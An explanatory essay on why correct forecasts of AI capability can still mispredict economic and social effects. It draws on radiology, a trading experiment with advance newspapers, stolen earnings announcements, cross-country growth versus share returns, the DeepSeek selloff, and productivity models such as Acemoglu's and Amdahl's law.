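# Why accurate forecasts of AI capabilities can still mispredict the effects of deployment

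## What a capability forecast says and what it leaves out

AI capability forecasting is the attempt to predict what AI systems will be able to do, and when. Forecasters mostly extrapolate from the computing power that developers use for training, from scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks that researchers use to compare models), or from the length of the tasks that systems complete on their own. People outside the field usually want these forecasts to help them predict something else, such as whether the economy will grow faster or whether a profession will survive. A forecast can be right about the systems even if the consequence people expected doesn't follow, or if something larger happens that nobody expected.

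Radiology is the best-known case. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning (the training of large neural networks on data), told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. He was soon right about test scores. Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, describes CheXNet, a model released in 2017 that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of board-certified radiologists. Later products beat doctors in benchmark tests on hundreds of diseases.

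The radiology profession did not collapse as predicted. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, cites an estimate that the number of active US radiologists rose by about 10% in ten years, with average pay of $571,000 in 2025. Ageing patients and wider insurance coverage account for part of the demand, so the growth does not prove that AI created work for radiologists.

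Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* concludes that Hinton was "not wrong in terms of the technology". The economist Joshua Gans, who heard the argument in 2016 and found it compelling at the time, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton had the expertise to predict that AI would take over the diagnostic task, but his advice to stop training people depended on facts about hospitals and medical work that lay outside his field. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, Hinton now concedes that he looked too narrowly at image analysis and expected change too soon, but he still thinks he had the direction right.

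### From computing power to consequences

*Capability* here means what an AI system can do, and a *capability trend* is how that changes over time. *Deployment* is the use of AI systems by people and organisations outside the test setting. *Impact* is a change that deployment causes in an economic, safety or social outcome. According to *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026), capability makes productivity possible but does not guarantee that any value results.

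A technology can be widely deployed without having the impact that justified its deployment. In the 1990s, for example, developers built software, far cruder than current models, to flag suspicious areas on mammograms. In trials, doctors with the software were more accurate than doctors without it, and by 2010 clinicians were using it on about 74% of US mammograms. But Mousa reports that researchers analysed 430,000 screening mammograms from 43 clinics and found that the seven clinics with the software carried out 20% more biopsies and detected no more cancer.

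In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is put into operational use and when society starts to change measurably. They point out that a computer scientist who predicts artificial general intelligence (roughly, systems that do most economically valuable work as well as people) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right, because the two are forecasting different events.

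Several steps separate computing power from a final outcome. A *mediating mechanism* is anything in those steps that changes the size, timing or direction of the impact. Six such mechanisms recur in the evidence on AI.

Forecasters understand the step from computing power to test scores best. Sarma and colleagues estimate that the training compute of leading models has grown by a factor of roughly four to six each year since 2010. Scaling laws, which are regularities observed across many training runs, link such inputs to performance. Each doubling of an input yields about the same fractional improvement. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% in 2024. The length of software tasks that AI agents complete half the time, measured by how long those tasks take human professionals, doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The trend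 has not slowed since. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, estimated that task milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted in January. Still, computing power is a rough proxy for capability, because the same amount can produce systems of quite different ability.

The *measurement gap* is the difference between performance on a test and useful performance in real conditions. In radiology, a tool's performance can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on data from other hospitals, because developers train on clear images with unambiguous diagnoses and hospitals calibrate their scanners differently. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as haemorrhages. In her review, Cotra notes that several AI systems earned perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, yet by August she had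 not seen an AI organise a child's birthday party from start to finish, though every component ability seemed to be there. She left open whether agents could already do it, but only with more money and trouble than a birthday party is worth.

Useful systems then have to reach users. *Adoption delay* is the time between a capability existing and its being widely and intensively used. A radiology model that reads scans without a doctor must meet stricter regulatory requirements than one that assists a doctor, and some malpractice insurers exclude diagnoses that software makes alone. Medicare and Medicaid, the US public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read. A higher benchmark score does not by itself loosen any of these rules. The length of the delay is hard to guess from history. American manufacturing saw sector-wide productivity gains two to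 four decades after it began to adopt electricity, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. These figures measure different things, since opening an account takes much less effort than reorganising a factory.

Once people use a system, how much more do they produce? A *bottleneck task* is a task that AI does not speed up and that therefore limits the gain to the whole process. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in 2012 in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. Suppose software cut that time to zero. The other 64% of the work would remain, so the same radiologist could handle at most 1/0.64, or about 1.6, times as many cases. (For someone who reads scans remotely all day the ceiling would be much higher.)

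A capability's effects also depend on *adaptation*, which is how users, firms, defenders and governments change their behavior in response to it. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, one Vancouver hospital found its radiologists 98% more productive on CT scans within a year. Doctors responded by ordering more scans. Imaging per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, and no radiologists lost their jobs. Adaptation can also reduce quality. In a 2004 trial, breast-screening specialists who worked with computer prompts caught barely half of the cancers, while a group reading the same films unaided caught 68%. The specialists with prompts apparently did worse because they took the absence of a prompt as reassurance.

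The last step is from changed output to the outcome the forecaster cared about, such as wages, profits or patients' health. *Value capture* is the division of a technology's gains among its makers, their competitors, workers and customers. With the same capability, faster reading might increase a software firm's profit, lower patients' bills or raise radiologists' pay. *Prior expectations* are what people already believed and acted on, so only a surprise changes the outcome. A hospital that has budgeted for better software has no reason to change its plans when the software arrives on schedule.

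### Two different errors

A forecast of consequences can fail because the capability forecast was wrong, as when the forecaster expected models to score 90% and they reached 60%. It can also fail when the capability forecast was right but the forecaster made a wrong assumption about what would follow. Hinton's error was mostly of this second kind. He assumed, without saying so, that once software read scans better than radiologists do, hospitals would stop needing radiologists. Chicago Booth Review finds that people forecasting job losses today make the same quick jump from what AI can do to what will happen to the worker.

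Better data on chips and benchmarks can correct a capability forecast, but not the rule that links capabilities to effects, which needs evidence about firms, laws, prices and habits. Much of the public dispute over AI and growth is about this rule. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) collects forecasts in which AI adds from 0.1% to 30% to annual growth over the next decade. It attributes the range to disagreements over which tasks AI can take on, how much institutions slow it down and whether it can automate innovation. The disagreement over tasks is partly about future capability, while the one over institutions is about what effects that capability will have.

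A wrong rule for predicting effects from capabilities can underestimate those effects as well as exaggerate them. In a survey of forecasts for 2025 that Epoch AI helped to analyse, the median answer was almost exactly right on a very hard mathematics benchmark but about half the true figure for AI companies' revenue. No one's rule covers some consequences, such as the extra biopsies from mammography software, which a comparison of accuracy scores doesn't include.

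### How much a perfect capability forecast would be worth

Suppose a forecaster could know future capability for certain. How much uncertainty about the outcome would remain? Probability theory has an exact answer. Let Y be the outcome, for instance economic growth, and C the level of capability. Variance, the usual measure of spread, is the average squared distance from the mean. The law of total variance is the identity

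Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|C)] + Var(E[Y|C])

Here E stands for an average and the vertical bar for "given". Total uncertainty about the outcome, measured as variance, equals the average variance within each capability level plus the variance of the average outcome across levels. Even a perfect forecast of C removes only the variance across levels, because the variance within levels comes from everything else that affects the outcome.

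In an invented example, two capability levels are equally likely. Growth averages 2% a year at the lower level and 3% at the higher one, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points at each level.

- Within levels, the variance is 1.5 squared, or 2.25.
- Between levels, each average lies half a point from the overall mean of 2.5%, so the variance is 0.5 squared, or 0.25.
- The total is 2.5.

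Perfect knowledge of capability therefore reduces the variance by a tenth, from 2.5 to 2.25. The standard deviation falls from about 1.58 points to 1.5, which is too small a change to matter much for fiscal planning.

Even that small gain assumes that the forecaster knows the correct average growth for each capability level. A forecaster might predict capability perfectly but use a rule that puts growth half a percentage point too high at both levels. This mistake adds 0.5 squared, or 0.25, to the expected squared error, bringing it back to 2.5, the same as for someone who ignored AI and always forecast 2.5% growth. If the rule is a full percentage point too high, the forecaster does worse than someone who ignored AI.

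The figure of one tenth depends on the numbers chosen. If average growth were 2% at the lower capability level and 10% at the higher one, with the same spread within each, knowing the level would remove about 88% of the variance in growth. So people who expect explosive growth past some threshold have good reason to care a great deal about capability forecasts, and people who expect modest effects at any level have much less reason to. Researchers can estimate the actual share from *conditional forecasts*, which are forecasts of an outcome on the assumption that some other event, such as rapid AI progress, has happened. Knowing the capability level also reduces the variance only on average. If growth varies more at high capability than at low, learning that capability will be high can leave a forecaster less sure about growth than before.

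A similar point holds for an outcome that either happens or does not. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a system has a 0.9 chance of reaching some level on tests. If it does, it has a 0.7 chance of working in real conditions. If it works, it has a 0.5 chance of being widely adopted within the period, and if it is widely adopted, a 0.6 chance of producing the predicted change. The probability of the whole sequence is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 0.19. Certainty about the first step would raise this only to 0.21, while certainty about adoption would raise it to 0.38.

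Such chains tend to produce estimates that are too low. Each probability should be conditional on the steps before it, but a forecaster may estimate the steps as if they were unrelated. Hospitals, for example, are more likely to buy a system that works well in real clinics. The larger problem is that a chain covers only one route to an outcome, and many outcomes have several. If three routes share the capability step and are otherwise independent, each with the probabilities above, the chance that at least one of them leads to the outcome is about 0.46, more than twice the figure for one route. Some routes also skip steps. Sarma and colleagues note that dangerous capabilities can have consequences before widespread deployment. A single capable attacker may be enough, in which case the 0.5 for wide adoption should be left out of the calculation.

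## Investors who were right about the economy and still lost money

If a perfect forecast of AI capability can leave most of an outcome uncertain, perfect forecasts of other things should too. Finance is a good place to check this, because researchers can record both what a trader knew and what the trader earned from it.

### Tomorrow's newspaper

The former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb conjectured that an investor who received each day's news 24 hours early would go bust in less than a year. Haghani, White and Bell (2024) tested a version of this idea in *When a Crystal Ball Isn't Enough to Make You Rich*. In November 2023 their investment firm, Elm Wealth, gave $50 each to 118 young adults with training in finance. More than 90% were graduate students in finance or business at four selective universities on the US east coast.

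Each player saw 15 front pages of the *Wall Street Journal* in random order, one from each year from 2008 to 2022. Elm Wealth had blacked out anything that revealed what share or bond prices did. Players traded before the events on the page took place. For example, a player who saw a Wednesday front page, which reports Tuesday's events, traded at Monday's closing prices, and the game closed the position at Tuesday's close. Players could bet on a rise or a fall in the S&P 500 (an index of large US companies' shares) and in 30-year US government bonds, with positions worth up to 50 times their money in each, or skip the day. All 15 days came from the more volatile half of trading days. A third had official employment reports, and another third had announcements from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Players kept whatever they ended with, up to $100.

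The average player finished with $51.62, a gain of 3.2% that is not statistically different from breaking even. About 45% lost money and 16% went bust, while 20% reached the $100 maximum. The average gain would have been zero if the players who went bust had needed to cover their debts.

Part of the trouble was that players often misjudged how prices would respond to the news. They got the direction right on 51.5% of their 2,067 trades. That would be only about 1.4 standard errors above chance even if the trades had been independent, and they were far from independent because everyone was betting on the same 30 price movements. Players did better with bonds (56.2% right) than with shares (48.2%), but they traded shares 40% more often. They were right about bonds 58% of the time on days with employment reports or Federal Reserve announcements, compared with 50% on other days.

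The difference between bonds and shares makes some sense, because a strong employment report usually lowers bond prices as investors come to expect higher interest rates. Its effect on shares is less clear, because a stronger economy raises profits but higher rates make future profits worth less today. Which effect is larger depends partly on what investors expected before the report, and a front page contains little about that. Several players said afterwards that they would have needed to know what investors were worrying about at the time.

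The players also sized their bets badly. *Leverage* is the size of a position divided by the trader's own money. Share trades had an average leverage of 13, so each 1% move in the index gained or lost a player 13% of the stake. On about 30% of the days they traded, players used total leverage above 20. On 17 occasions they used leverage of 100, which gave them a nearly even chance of losing everything. They also didn't bet more when they were more likely to be right. On 8 of the 30 opportunities, about two-thirds of bets went the right way, but the positions were no larger than usual.

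With too much leverage, a player can guess right more often than not and still lose money. Suppose a player trades shares on all 15 days, is right on 8 and wrong on 7, and the index moves by 1.75% each time. With leverage of 20, each correct trade multiplies the stake by 1.35 and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.65. The player ends with 1.35⁸ × 0.65⁷, or about 0.54 of the original money. With leverage of 6, the multipliers are 1.105 and 0.895, and the same guesses produce a gain of about 2%. The results differ because a gain and a loss of the same percentage do not cancel out (1.35 × 0.65 is about 0.88), and the shortfall grows quickly with the size of the bet.

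The Kelly criterion is a formula for the bet size that makes a stake grow fastest over many bets. For a trade that gains or loses the same percentage, the best leverage is

(2p − 1)/σ

where p is the chance of being right and σ is the size of the move. A player who expected to be right 55% of the time, with moves of 1.75%, should have used leverage of 0.1/0.0175, or about 6. For bonds, which move less, the figure is 8. At the accuracy the players actually had, leverage in shares should have been below 2.

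Elm Wealth recalculated the game's results using the players' actual guesses and a constant leverage of 6 for shares and 8 for bonds. The average gain rose from 3.2% to 10%, nobody went bust, and the proportion of players who lost more than half their stake fell from 28% to 4%. Sensible bet sizes would have prevented most of the large losses, but they could not have made much money from guesses that were barely better than chance.

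### People who could read it

Elm Wealth then invited five veterans to play, including the head of trading at a large US bank and the founder of a large hedge fund. All five made money, finishing with an average of 2.3 times their starting wealth (range 1.2 to 5.6). They were right on 63% of their trades, passed up about a third of the opportunities, and bet heavily on days when they presumably felt sure. Elm Wealth also found that a simple rule would have been right about 60% of the time. The rule is to bet against bonds when most of the news items suggest a stronger economy, higher inflation or a stricter central bank, with a similar checklist for shares. Combined with sensible bet sizes, it would have multiplied starting wealth by 2.4.

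Haghani and colleagues credit the veterans' success mostly to how they sized their bets, but the researchers' figures suggest that reading the news mattered at least as much. With sensible bet sizes, the students' guesses, which were right 51.5% of the time, would have earned 10%, while the rule's guesses, which were right 60% of the time, would have earned 140%. Most of that difference comes from the rule's higher accuracy.

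Neither result is as solid as the main experiment. Five people are a small sample, they played without supervision, and they had presumably been working in markets on many of the days used. The rule looks as if somebody wrote it knowing the answers. For example, it treats higher energy prices as good news for shares, which few people would have included beforehand. The students had little reason to be careful with $50 of someone else's money. About 60,000 people have since played online with play money and done substantially worse, according to Elm Wealth (2026). The firm has also let four AI models play ten rounds each. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that Claude ended with the most money on average, followed by ChatGPT, while Grok roughly broke even. All the days date from before 2023, so the models' training data may have included the market's reaction.

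Still, the veterans' results suggest that advance news has some value. Elm Wealth calculates that a typically cautious investor who could read the front pages correctly 60% of the time should pay up to 21% of their wealth to see 15 of them. The front page doesn't show how an event will move prices, and some people are better than others at working that out. Six online players avoided having to work it out by replaying the game until they had learned every price movement, and they multiplied their money 70,575 times.

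### Stolen announcements

News about a particular company might be easier to trade on than the general news on front pages. Between 2010 and 2015, a criminal ring more or less tested this. *Price revelation from insider trading* (Akey, Grégoire and Martineau, 2022) describes the scheme. Companies send their earnings announcements to a newswire service several hours before publication. Hackers broke into the three largest newswires, copied the announcements and passed them to traders, who bought or sold the shares during the afternoon and took their profits once the news was out. The SEC, the US financial markets regulator, charged the ring with making more than $100 million.

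Foreknowledge made the traders a lot of money, but it was a limited guide to how share prices would respond. *The signal quality of earnings announcements* (Xie, 2020) compares the announcements they traded on with those they passed over. They traded on 1,029 and ignored another 10,100 released on the same days through the same newswires, according to *Knowing the Future Isn't That Helpful* (Levine, 2019). When Xie ranked the announcements by share price response, only 31% of the traders' picks fell in the top or bottom tenth, compared with the 20% expected from random choice. The shares they picked moved by 5.15% on average, compared with 11.3% for those in the extreme tenths. From a model of the traders' choices, Xie estimated a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.4, so the part of the price response they could not read from an announcement was about two and a half times as large as the part they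 could. Levine adds that the SEC alleged a 77% success rate for some of the hackers.

These traders knew a company's profits for certain and were still wrong about the share price perhaps a quarter of the time. As in the newspaper game, a share price moves on the difference between the results and what investors had expected, and an announcement contains only the results. The traders seem to have understood this. They were 40% more likely to trade when profits and revenue had both surprised in the same direction, and less likely to trade when analysts disagreed about what to expect.

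The 31% may not be a ceiling on what foresight can do. The ring preferred shares that were easy to buy and sell quickly, which are not always the ones that move most, and it may have wanted to avoid attention. Accounts of the traders' skill also differ. Xie describes them as sophisticated investors, including former hedge fund managers, but according to Akey and colleagues most were relatives and friends of the hackers who used personal brokerage accounts. A Rotman School of Management article about the study by Akey and colleagues describes the traders' choices more positively, as favouring large, well-covered companies and announcements in which the figures and the text gave similar signals.

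Trading on the forecast also used up part of its value within a few hours. Akey and colleagues compared companies whose newswire the ring had hacked with companies whose newswire was secure. For a surprise of a given size, the share prices of companies with a hacked newswire responded 15% less after publication, because the ring's trades had already moved them.

The ring could be wrong a quarter of the time and still profit because it placed about a thousand bets and could skip any announcement it found confusing. Someone deciding whether to train as a radiologist makes only one bet and cannot wait for a clearer case.

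### A century of growth and share returns

Many investors buy shares in countries that they expect to grow quickly, and they are often right about the growth. Ritter (2005), in *Economic growth and equity returns*, compared growth in gross domestic product (GDP, an economy's total output) per head with share returns after inflation. The correlation was −0.37 across 16 countries from 1900 to 2002 and −0.08 across 19 countries from 1970 to 2002, on a scale from −1 (the two move in exactly opposite directions) to 1 (they rise together perfectly). Among the 16 countries, output per head grew fastest in Japan, at 2.9% a year, and slowest in South Africa, at 0.9%, but shares returned 4.1% a year in Japan and 6.7% in South Africa.

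The data are too thin to show that growth is bad for shareholders. If growth and returns were unrelated, 16% of samples of this size would still show a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.37 (a p-value of 0.16), and 75% would show one at least as far from zero as −0.08. A 95% confidence interval around the century-long figure runs from about −0.73 to +0.15, which rules out a strong positive link but not a weak positive one or none.

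Hsu, Ritter and colleagues (2022), in *What Matters More for Emerging Markets Investors*, repeated the exercise with more countries and later data.

| Study | Countries | Period | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ritter | 16 developed | 1900–2002 | −0.37 | 0.16 |
| Ritter | 19, mostly developed | 1970–2002 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Ritter | 13, mainly emerging | 1988–2002 | 0.02 | 0.94 |
| Hsu and colleagues | 21 developed | 1900–2019 | −0.31 | 0.17 |
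| Hsu and colleagues | 15 emerging | 1988–2019 | 0.19 | 0.50 |

Hsu and colleagues point out that even these p-values are probably too low, because the calculation treats each country as a separate piece of evidence, although countries such as Belgium and the Netherlands tend to grow together. The estimates also shift with small choices of method. Ritter's −0.08 becomes 0.007 when he uses compound growth rates instead of simple averages. For the emerging markets, Hsu and colleagues measured Chinese returns with the shares that Chinese residents could buy, which gained 4.4% a year. Their correlation would turn negative if they used Ritter's earlier index, which was made up mainly of Chinese companies listed abroad and lost money. The link is also stronger with total GDP than with GDP per head, partly because of South Africa, whose population has grown from about 5 million to 58 million since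 1900. Because one country or one definition can flip the sign, the evidence is better described as showing no reliable link than a negative one.

*Is there a link between GDP growth and emerging market returns?* (Swedroe, 2022) describes research by the fund manager Dimensional on how investors would have done if they had known each country's growth for the coming year. In developed markets from 1975 to 2014, the faster-growing half of countries returned 11.2% a year and the slower half 13.2%. In emerging markets from 1995 to 2014, the faster half returned 13.5% and the slower half 11.4%. Neither difference was close to statistically significant.

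Some evidence does link economic growth to share returns, though much of it doesn't test whether faster-growing countries have higher returns. CFA Institute's *Myth-Busting* (2023), for example, follows each country through time. In 14 developed markets, the median correlation between growth and share returns over ten-year windows rose from 0.2 in 1900–1959 to 0.6 in 2000–2020. In the US, shares and the economy moved together for most of the past 120 years. However, that comparison pairs each year's growth with the previous year's share returns, because share prices move first. To profit from the link, an investor would have to foresee growth before other investors do.

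Cornell (2010), in *Economic Growth and Equity Investing*, goes further and calls share performance "inextricably linked" to growth. He uses growth theory to argue that investors should expect long-run real returns of no more than about 4% a year. That limit applies to shares in general, so growth can still be a poor guide to which country's shares will do best. Ritter accepts that recessions hurt share prices and that unexpected changes in growth move them in the short run. He also thinks that an economy that shrinks for a long time is probably bad for its shareholders. But he claims that, among countries that do grow, it hardly matters to shareholders whether the rate is 3% or 7%.

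### Where the growth goes

Much of an economy's growth happens in companies that today's shareholders do not own. Railways made up 63% of the value of the US stock market in 1900 and make up about 0.2% now. By 2000, more than a third of the market consisted of information technology and pharmaceutical companies, in industries that had barely existed a century before. Someone who held the whole market in 1900 had to buy shares in those companies as they appeared. Existing companies sell new shares too. If a company's profits double and so does the number of its shares, each share earns what it did before. This is called *dilution*, and its effect seems to be large. *Net Buybacks and the Seven Dwarfs* (L'Her, Masmoudi and Krishnamoorthy, 2018) found that net buybacks (shares that companies buy back, minus those they issue) explain more than 80% of the differences in returns between countries.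 *Long-Term Investing in Emerging Markets* (2025) also notes that new shares often undermine growth in earnings per share.

Hsu and colleagues therefore tried earnings per share as a predictor. In 15 emerging markets from the mid-1990s to 2019, growth in earnings per share had a correlation of 0.54 with share returns (p = 0.04), compared with 0.27 for growth in GDP per head (p = 0.34). This helps forecasters less than the correlation suggests, because they would first have to forecast earnings per share, which are already close to the outcome they want to predict.

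How much shareholders gain seems to depend on whether rivals can enter the business and push prices down. When they can, better technology leads to cheaper products and higher wages but does little for profits. It can even hurt owners by making their existing equipment obsolete. Airlines and car makers grew enormously in the twentieth century, but Ritter observes that airlines have not made their owners rich, nor have car companies in recent decades. Cigarette companies were in decline and paid enormous legal settlements, yet rewarded their shareholders very well. Shareholders can also do well in growing industries, as those of IBM and Merck did.

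Investors' returns also depend on the price they pay at the start. If everyone expects a country to grow fast, buyers bid up its shares until their price-earnings ratio (the price of a share divided by the yearly profit per share) is much higher than elsewhere. The country may then grow as fast as expected without earning those buyers anything extra. Ritter (2012), in *Is Economic Growth Good for Investors?*, concludes that investors overpay for the growth they expect by more than they gain from growth they didn't expect.

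The combined effect is a matter of arithmetic. Ritter uses a standard formula in which the expected return equals the dividend yield (yearly dividends divided by the share price) plus the growth rate of dividends per share. That formula assumes a constant ratio of price to dividends. If profits keep pace with the economy and the price-earnings ratio can change, the return each year is roughly

dividend yield + economic growth − dilution + change in the price-earnings ratio

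Consider two invented economies over 20 years, with every figure adjusted for inflation.

| | Fast economy | Slow economy |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | 6% | 2% |
| Dilution | −3% | 0% |
| Dividend yield | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| Price-earnings ratio | falls from 30 to 15 | steady |
| Yearly effect of the ratio | −3.4% | 0% |
| Return to shareholders | about 1% | about 6.5% |

The effect of the falling ratio comes from spreading a halving over 20 years: 0.5 to the power 1/20 is 0.966, a loss of 3.4% a year. After two decades the fast economy is 3.2 times its original size, and its shareholders have gained about 22%. The slow economy has grown by about half, and its shareholders have three and a half times their money. (The table holds the fast economy's dividend yield at 1.5%. If companies paid out a constant share of profits instead, the yield would rise as prices fell, and the return would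 be about 1.6%.)

An investor who correctly forecast 6% growth and chose the fast economy for that reason still got a poor return. The forecast would have been valuable if other investors had expected 2%, because the shares would then have been cheap. If the ratio had started at 15 and stayed there, with a yield of 3%, the fast economy would have returned about 6% a year despite the dilution.

### Nvidia and the cheaper model

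An AI case followed the same steps in less than a year. On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well on reasoning tests as the best model OpenAI was then selling. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run for the underlying model cost under $6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. On 27 January, shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, fell by 17%. The company lost almost $600 billion of market value, then the largest one-day loss in US stock market history.

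Investors who sold that day were right that developers could now build a strong model with less computing power than many had assumed, but they also inferred that AI companies would need fewer chips. Within two weeks, Alphabet and Amazon announced plans for about $75 billion and $100 billion of capital spending in 2025, well above the year before, with much of it for AI. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from $35.6 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2025 to $51.2 billion in the quarter that ended in October.

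Whether cheaper computation reduces spending on chips depends on how strongly demand responds to price. The *price elasticity of demand*, ε, is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If ε is constant, total spending is proportional to the price raised to the power 1 − ε. If the cost of a given amount of AI work falls by 90%, spending falls by 37% when ε is 0.8 but rises by 58% when ε is 1.2. Investors could not have determined from DeepSeek's test scores or training costs whether the true elasticity was above or below 1.

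Cheaper models may not have caused the later boom in chip sales. The large technology companies had already been planning to spend more, reasoning models use a lot of computation each time they answer a question, and demand for AI services was growing faster than forecasters of AI companies' revenue had expected. The investors who sold Nvidia shares weren't necessarily foolish either. The share price before 27 January reflected expectations of years of rapid growth, and a new reason to doubt that growth could justify a lower price even if the doubt later proved wrong.

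People who bought that evening, correctly expecting demand for chips to hold up, also had losses by early April. New US tariffs had pulled the whole market down, and Nvidia's shares were about 20% below their closing price on the day of the DeepSeek fall. The shares reached a record high by late June, but a buyer with 5x leverage would have been wiped out in April and missed the recovery that the forecast implied.

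### Outcomes that have no price

Unlike most outcomes that people want to predict from AI progress, a share price already reflects what investors believe about the future, so investors gain no advantage from a forecast that everybody shares, however accurate it is. An employer, by contrast, pays a nurse for this year's work and does not add a premium for what nurses with better software may achieve in 2035. A widely believed forecast that software will raise nurses' productivity can therefore still be a useful guide to their later pay. Likewise, a certain kind of accident can still happen when most people expect it, and a candidate whom everyone expects to win an election can still take office.

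Expectations affect these outcomes through what people do in response, usually more slowly. Students who hear that AI will replace a profession may avoid it, and the resulting shortage may raise the pay of those who stayed. A software company that believes a warning about an attack may repair the flaw in time, which makes the warning look mistaken afterwards. No trader closes the gap within hours, as the newswire ring partly did, and people may ignore a good forecast for years.

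The finding that growth is a poor guide to share returns does not extend to living standards. Ritter stresses that people in richer countries earn higher real wages and live longer, and that workers and consumers may benefit from growth even when the owners of companies do not. Competition is one reason for the difference. Someone using a correct forecast of AI-driven growth to predict wages would therefore have an easier task than someone using it to choose shares, but would still have to work out how much growth a given gain in capability produces.

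## What economic models say a capability gain is worth

Economists have several ways to estimate how much a gain in AI capability would raise output. In the best-known cautious calculation, AI raises productivity by less than 1% over ten years. In some other models, output eventually grows without limit. The results differ partly because some economists assume a better chatbot and others a machine that can do any job, but even economists who assume the same AI can get very different results.

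### Four numbers multiplied together

The cautious calculation is the work of the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who first circulated it in 2024. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, relies on Hulten's theorem, a result about how savings in one part of an economy add up. It concerns total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. When some tasks become slightly cheaper, TFP rises by roughly those tasks' share of all costs, times the proportion by which they have become cheaper. Acemoglu uses four inputs:

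- Language models could affect 19.9% of US work, weighted by wages.
- It would pay to automate 23% of that work within ten years.
- On those tasks, AI saves 27% of the labour cost.
- Labour makes up 57% of what the tasks cost.

The product is 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57, or about 0.7% over the decade, which is less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

Only the first input is purely about what AI can do. The second compares the price of building and running a system with the wages it would save, and it comes from a study of computer vision, a different technology. The third averages early studies of call-centre workers and people doing writing tasks, so it also depends on how those people used the tools. The fourth is a fact about costs. Acemoglu thinks the third input may be too high for much of the economy, because the studies covered tasks that are easy for AI. AI Frontiers explains that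 he counts a task as easy when success is simple to measure and follows directly from the action taken. By this standard, transcribing audio is easy and diagnosing a cough is hard.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reruns the calculation for the more capable models it projects. It replaces the 27% productivity boost with 175.1% and drops the 23%, the share of tasks worth automating, from the multiplication. The result is about 20%, or 28 times Acemoglu's. The larger boost accounts for a factor of 6.5. The remaining factor of 4.3 comes from leaving out profitability, not from greater capability.

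The rerun also treats a productivity boost as a cost saving. Someone who becomes 175% more productive finishes the same work in 1/2.75, or 36%, of the time, which saves 64% of the labour. The table shows how much these choices change the result.

| Inputs | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu's four | 0.7% |
| Saving raised from 27% to 64% | 1.7% |
| The same, with all exposed tasks worth automating | 7.2% |
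| Boost of 175.1% used as the saving, all exposed tasks worth automating | 20% |

The last three rows use the same capability forecast, but the largest result is twelve times the smallest. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel also disputed Acemoglu's choice of inputs. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that Aghion and Bunel calculated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, about what Acemoglu expects for the whole decade.

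### The work that AI leaves alone

Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes. For large ones, a better starting point is a formula that computer engineers know as Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1/((1 − s) + s/k)

Here s is the share of the work that AI takes over, and k is how many times faster AI does it. The denominator is the time the job now takes, as a fraction of the original time. The earlier calculation about radiologists was a special case in which AI did its share of the work instantly.

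| Share automated (s) | Speed-up if k = 10 | Speed-up if k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 |
| 100% | 10 | 1,000 |

Suppose AI already works ten times as fast as people. If it does half the work in a job, making it a hundred times faster still speeds up the whole job by only about a tenth, because the tasks left to people take as long as before. If it does 95% of the work, the same improvement nearly triples the speed. A forecaster who knows how fast AI is improving can therefore predict little about the result without also knowing how much work remains for people.

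The formula also shows how extrapolating from small effects can mislead. Suppose a job consists of ten equally long tasks, and each year AI takes over one more and does it 1,000 times faster than a person. After five years the job goes twice as fast, an average gain of 15% a year. If that trend continued, the speed-up would be 3.5 times after nine years and 4 times after ten. The formula instead gives 9.9 times and 1,000 times. A real jump would probably be less abrupt, since the last tasks may take much longer to automate than the first, and few customers would want a thousand times as much output. Still, several years of small gains would be weak evidence that later gains will also be small.

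In estimates for science, the gain depends heavily on the share of work that is not automated. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026) reports work by the economist Ben Jones and co-authors suggesting that if AI did all research work that needs no physical activity, output could rise as much as 15-fold in computer science and statistics. In chemistry and biology it could rise only three- or four-fold, because laboratory work would limit it. In Amdahl's formula, if AI is very fast, a 15-fold gain corresponds to automating 93% of the work, and a three- or four-fold gain to automating 67% to 75%.

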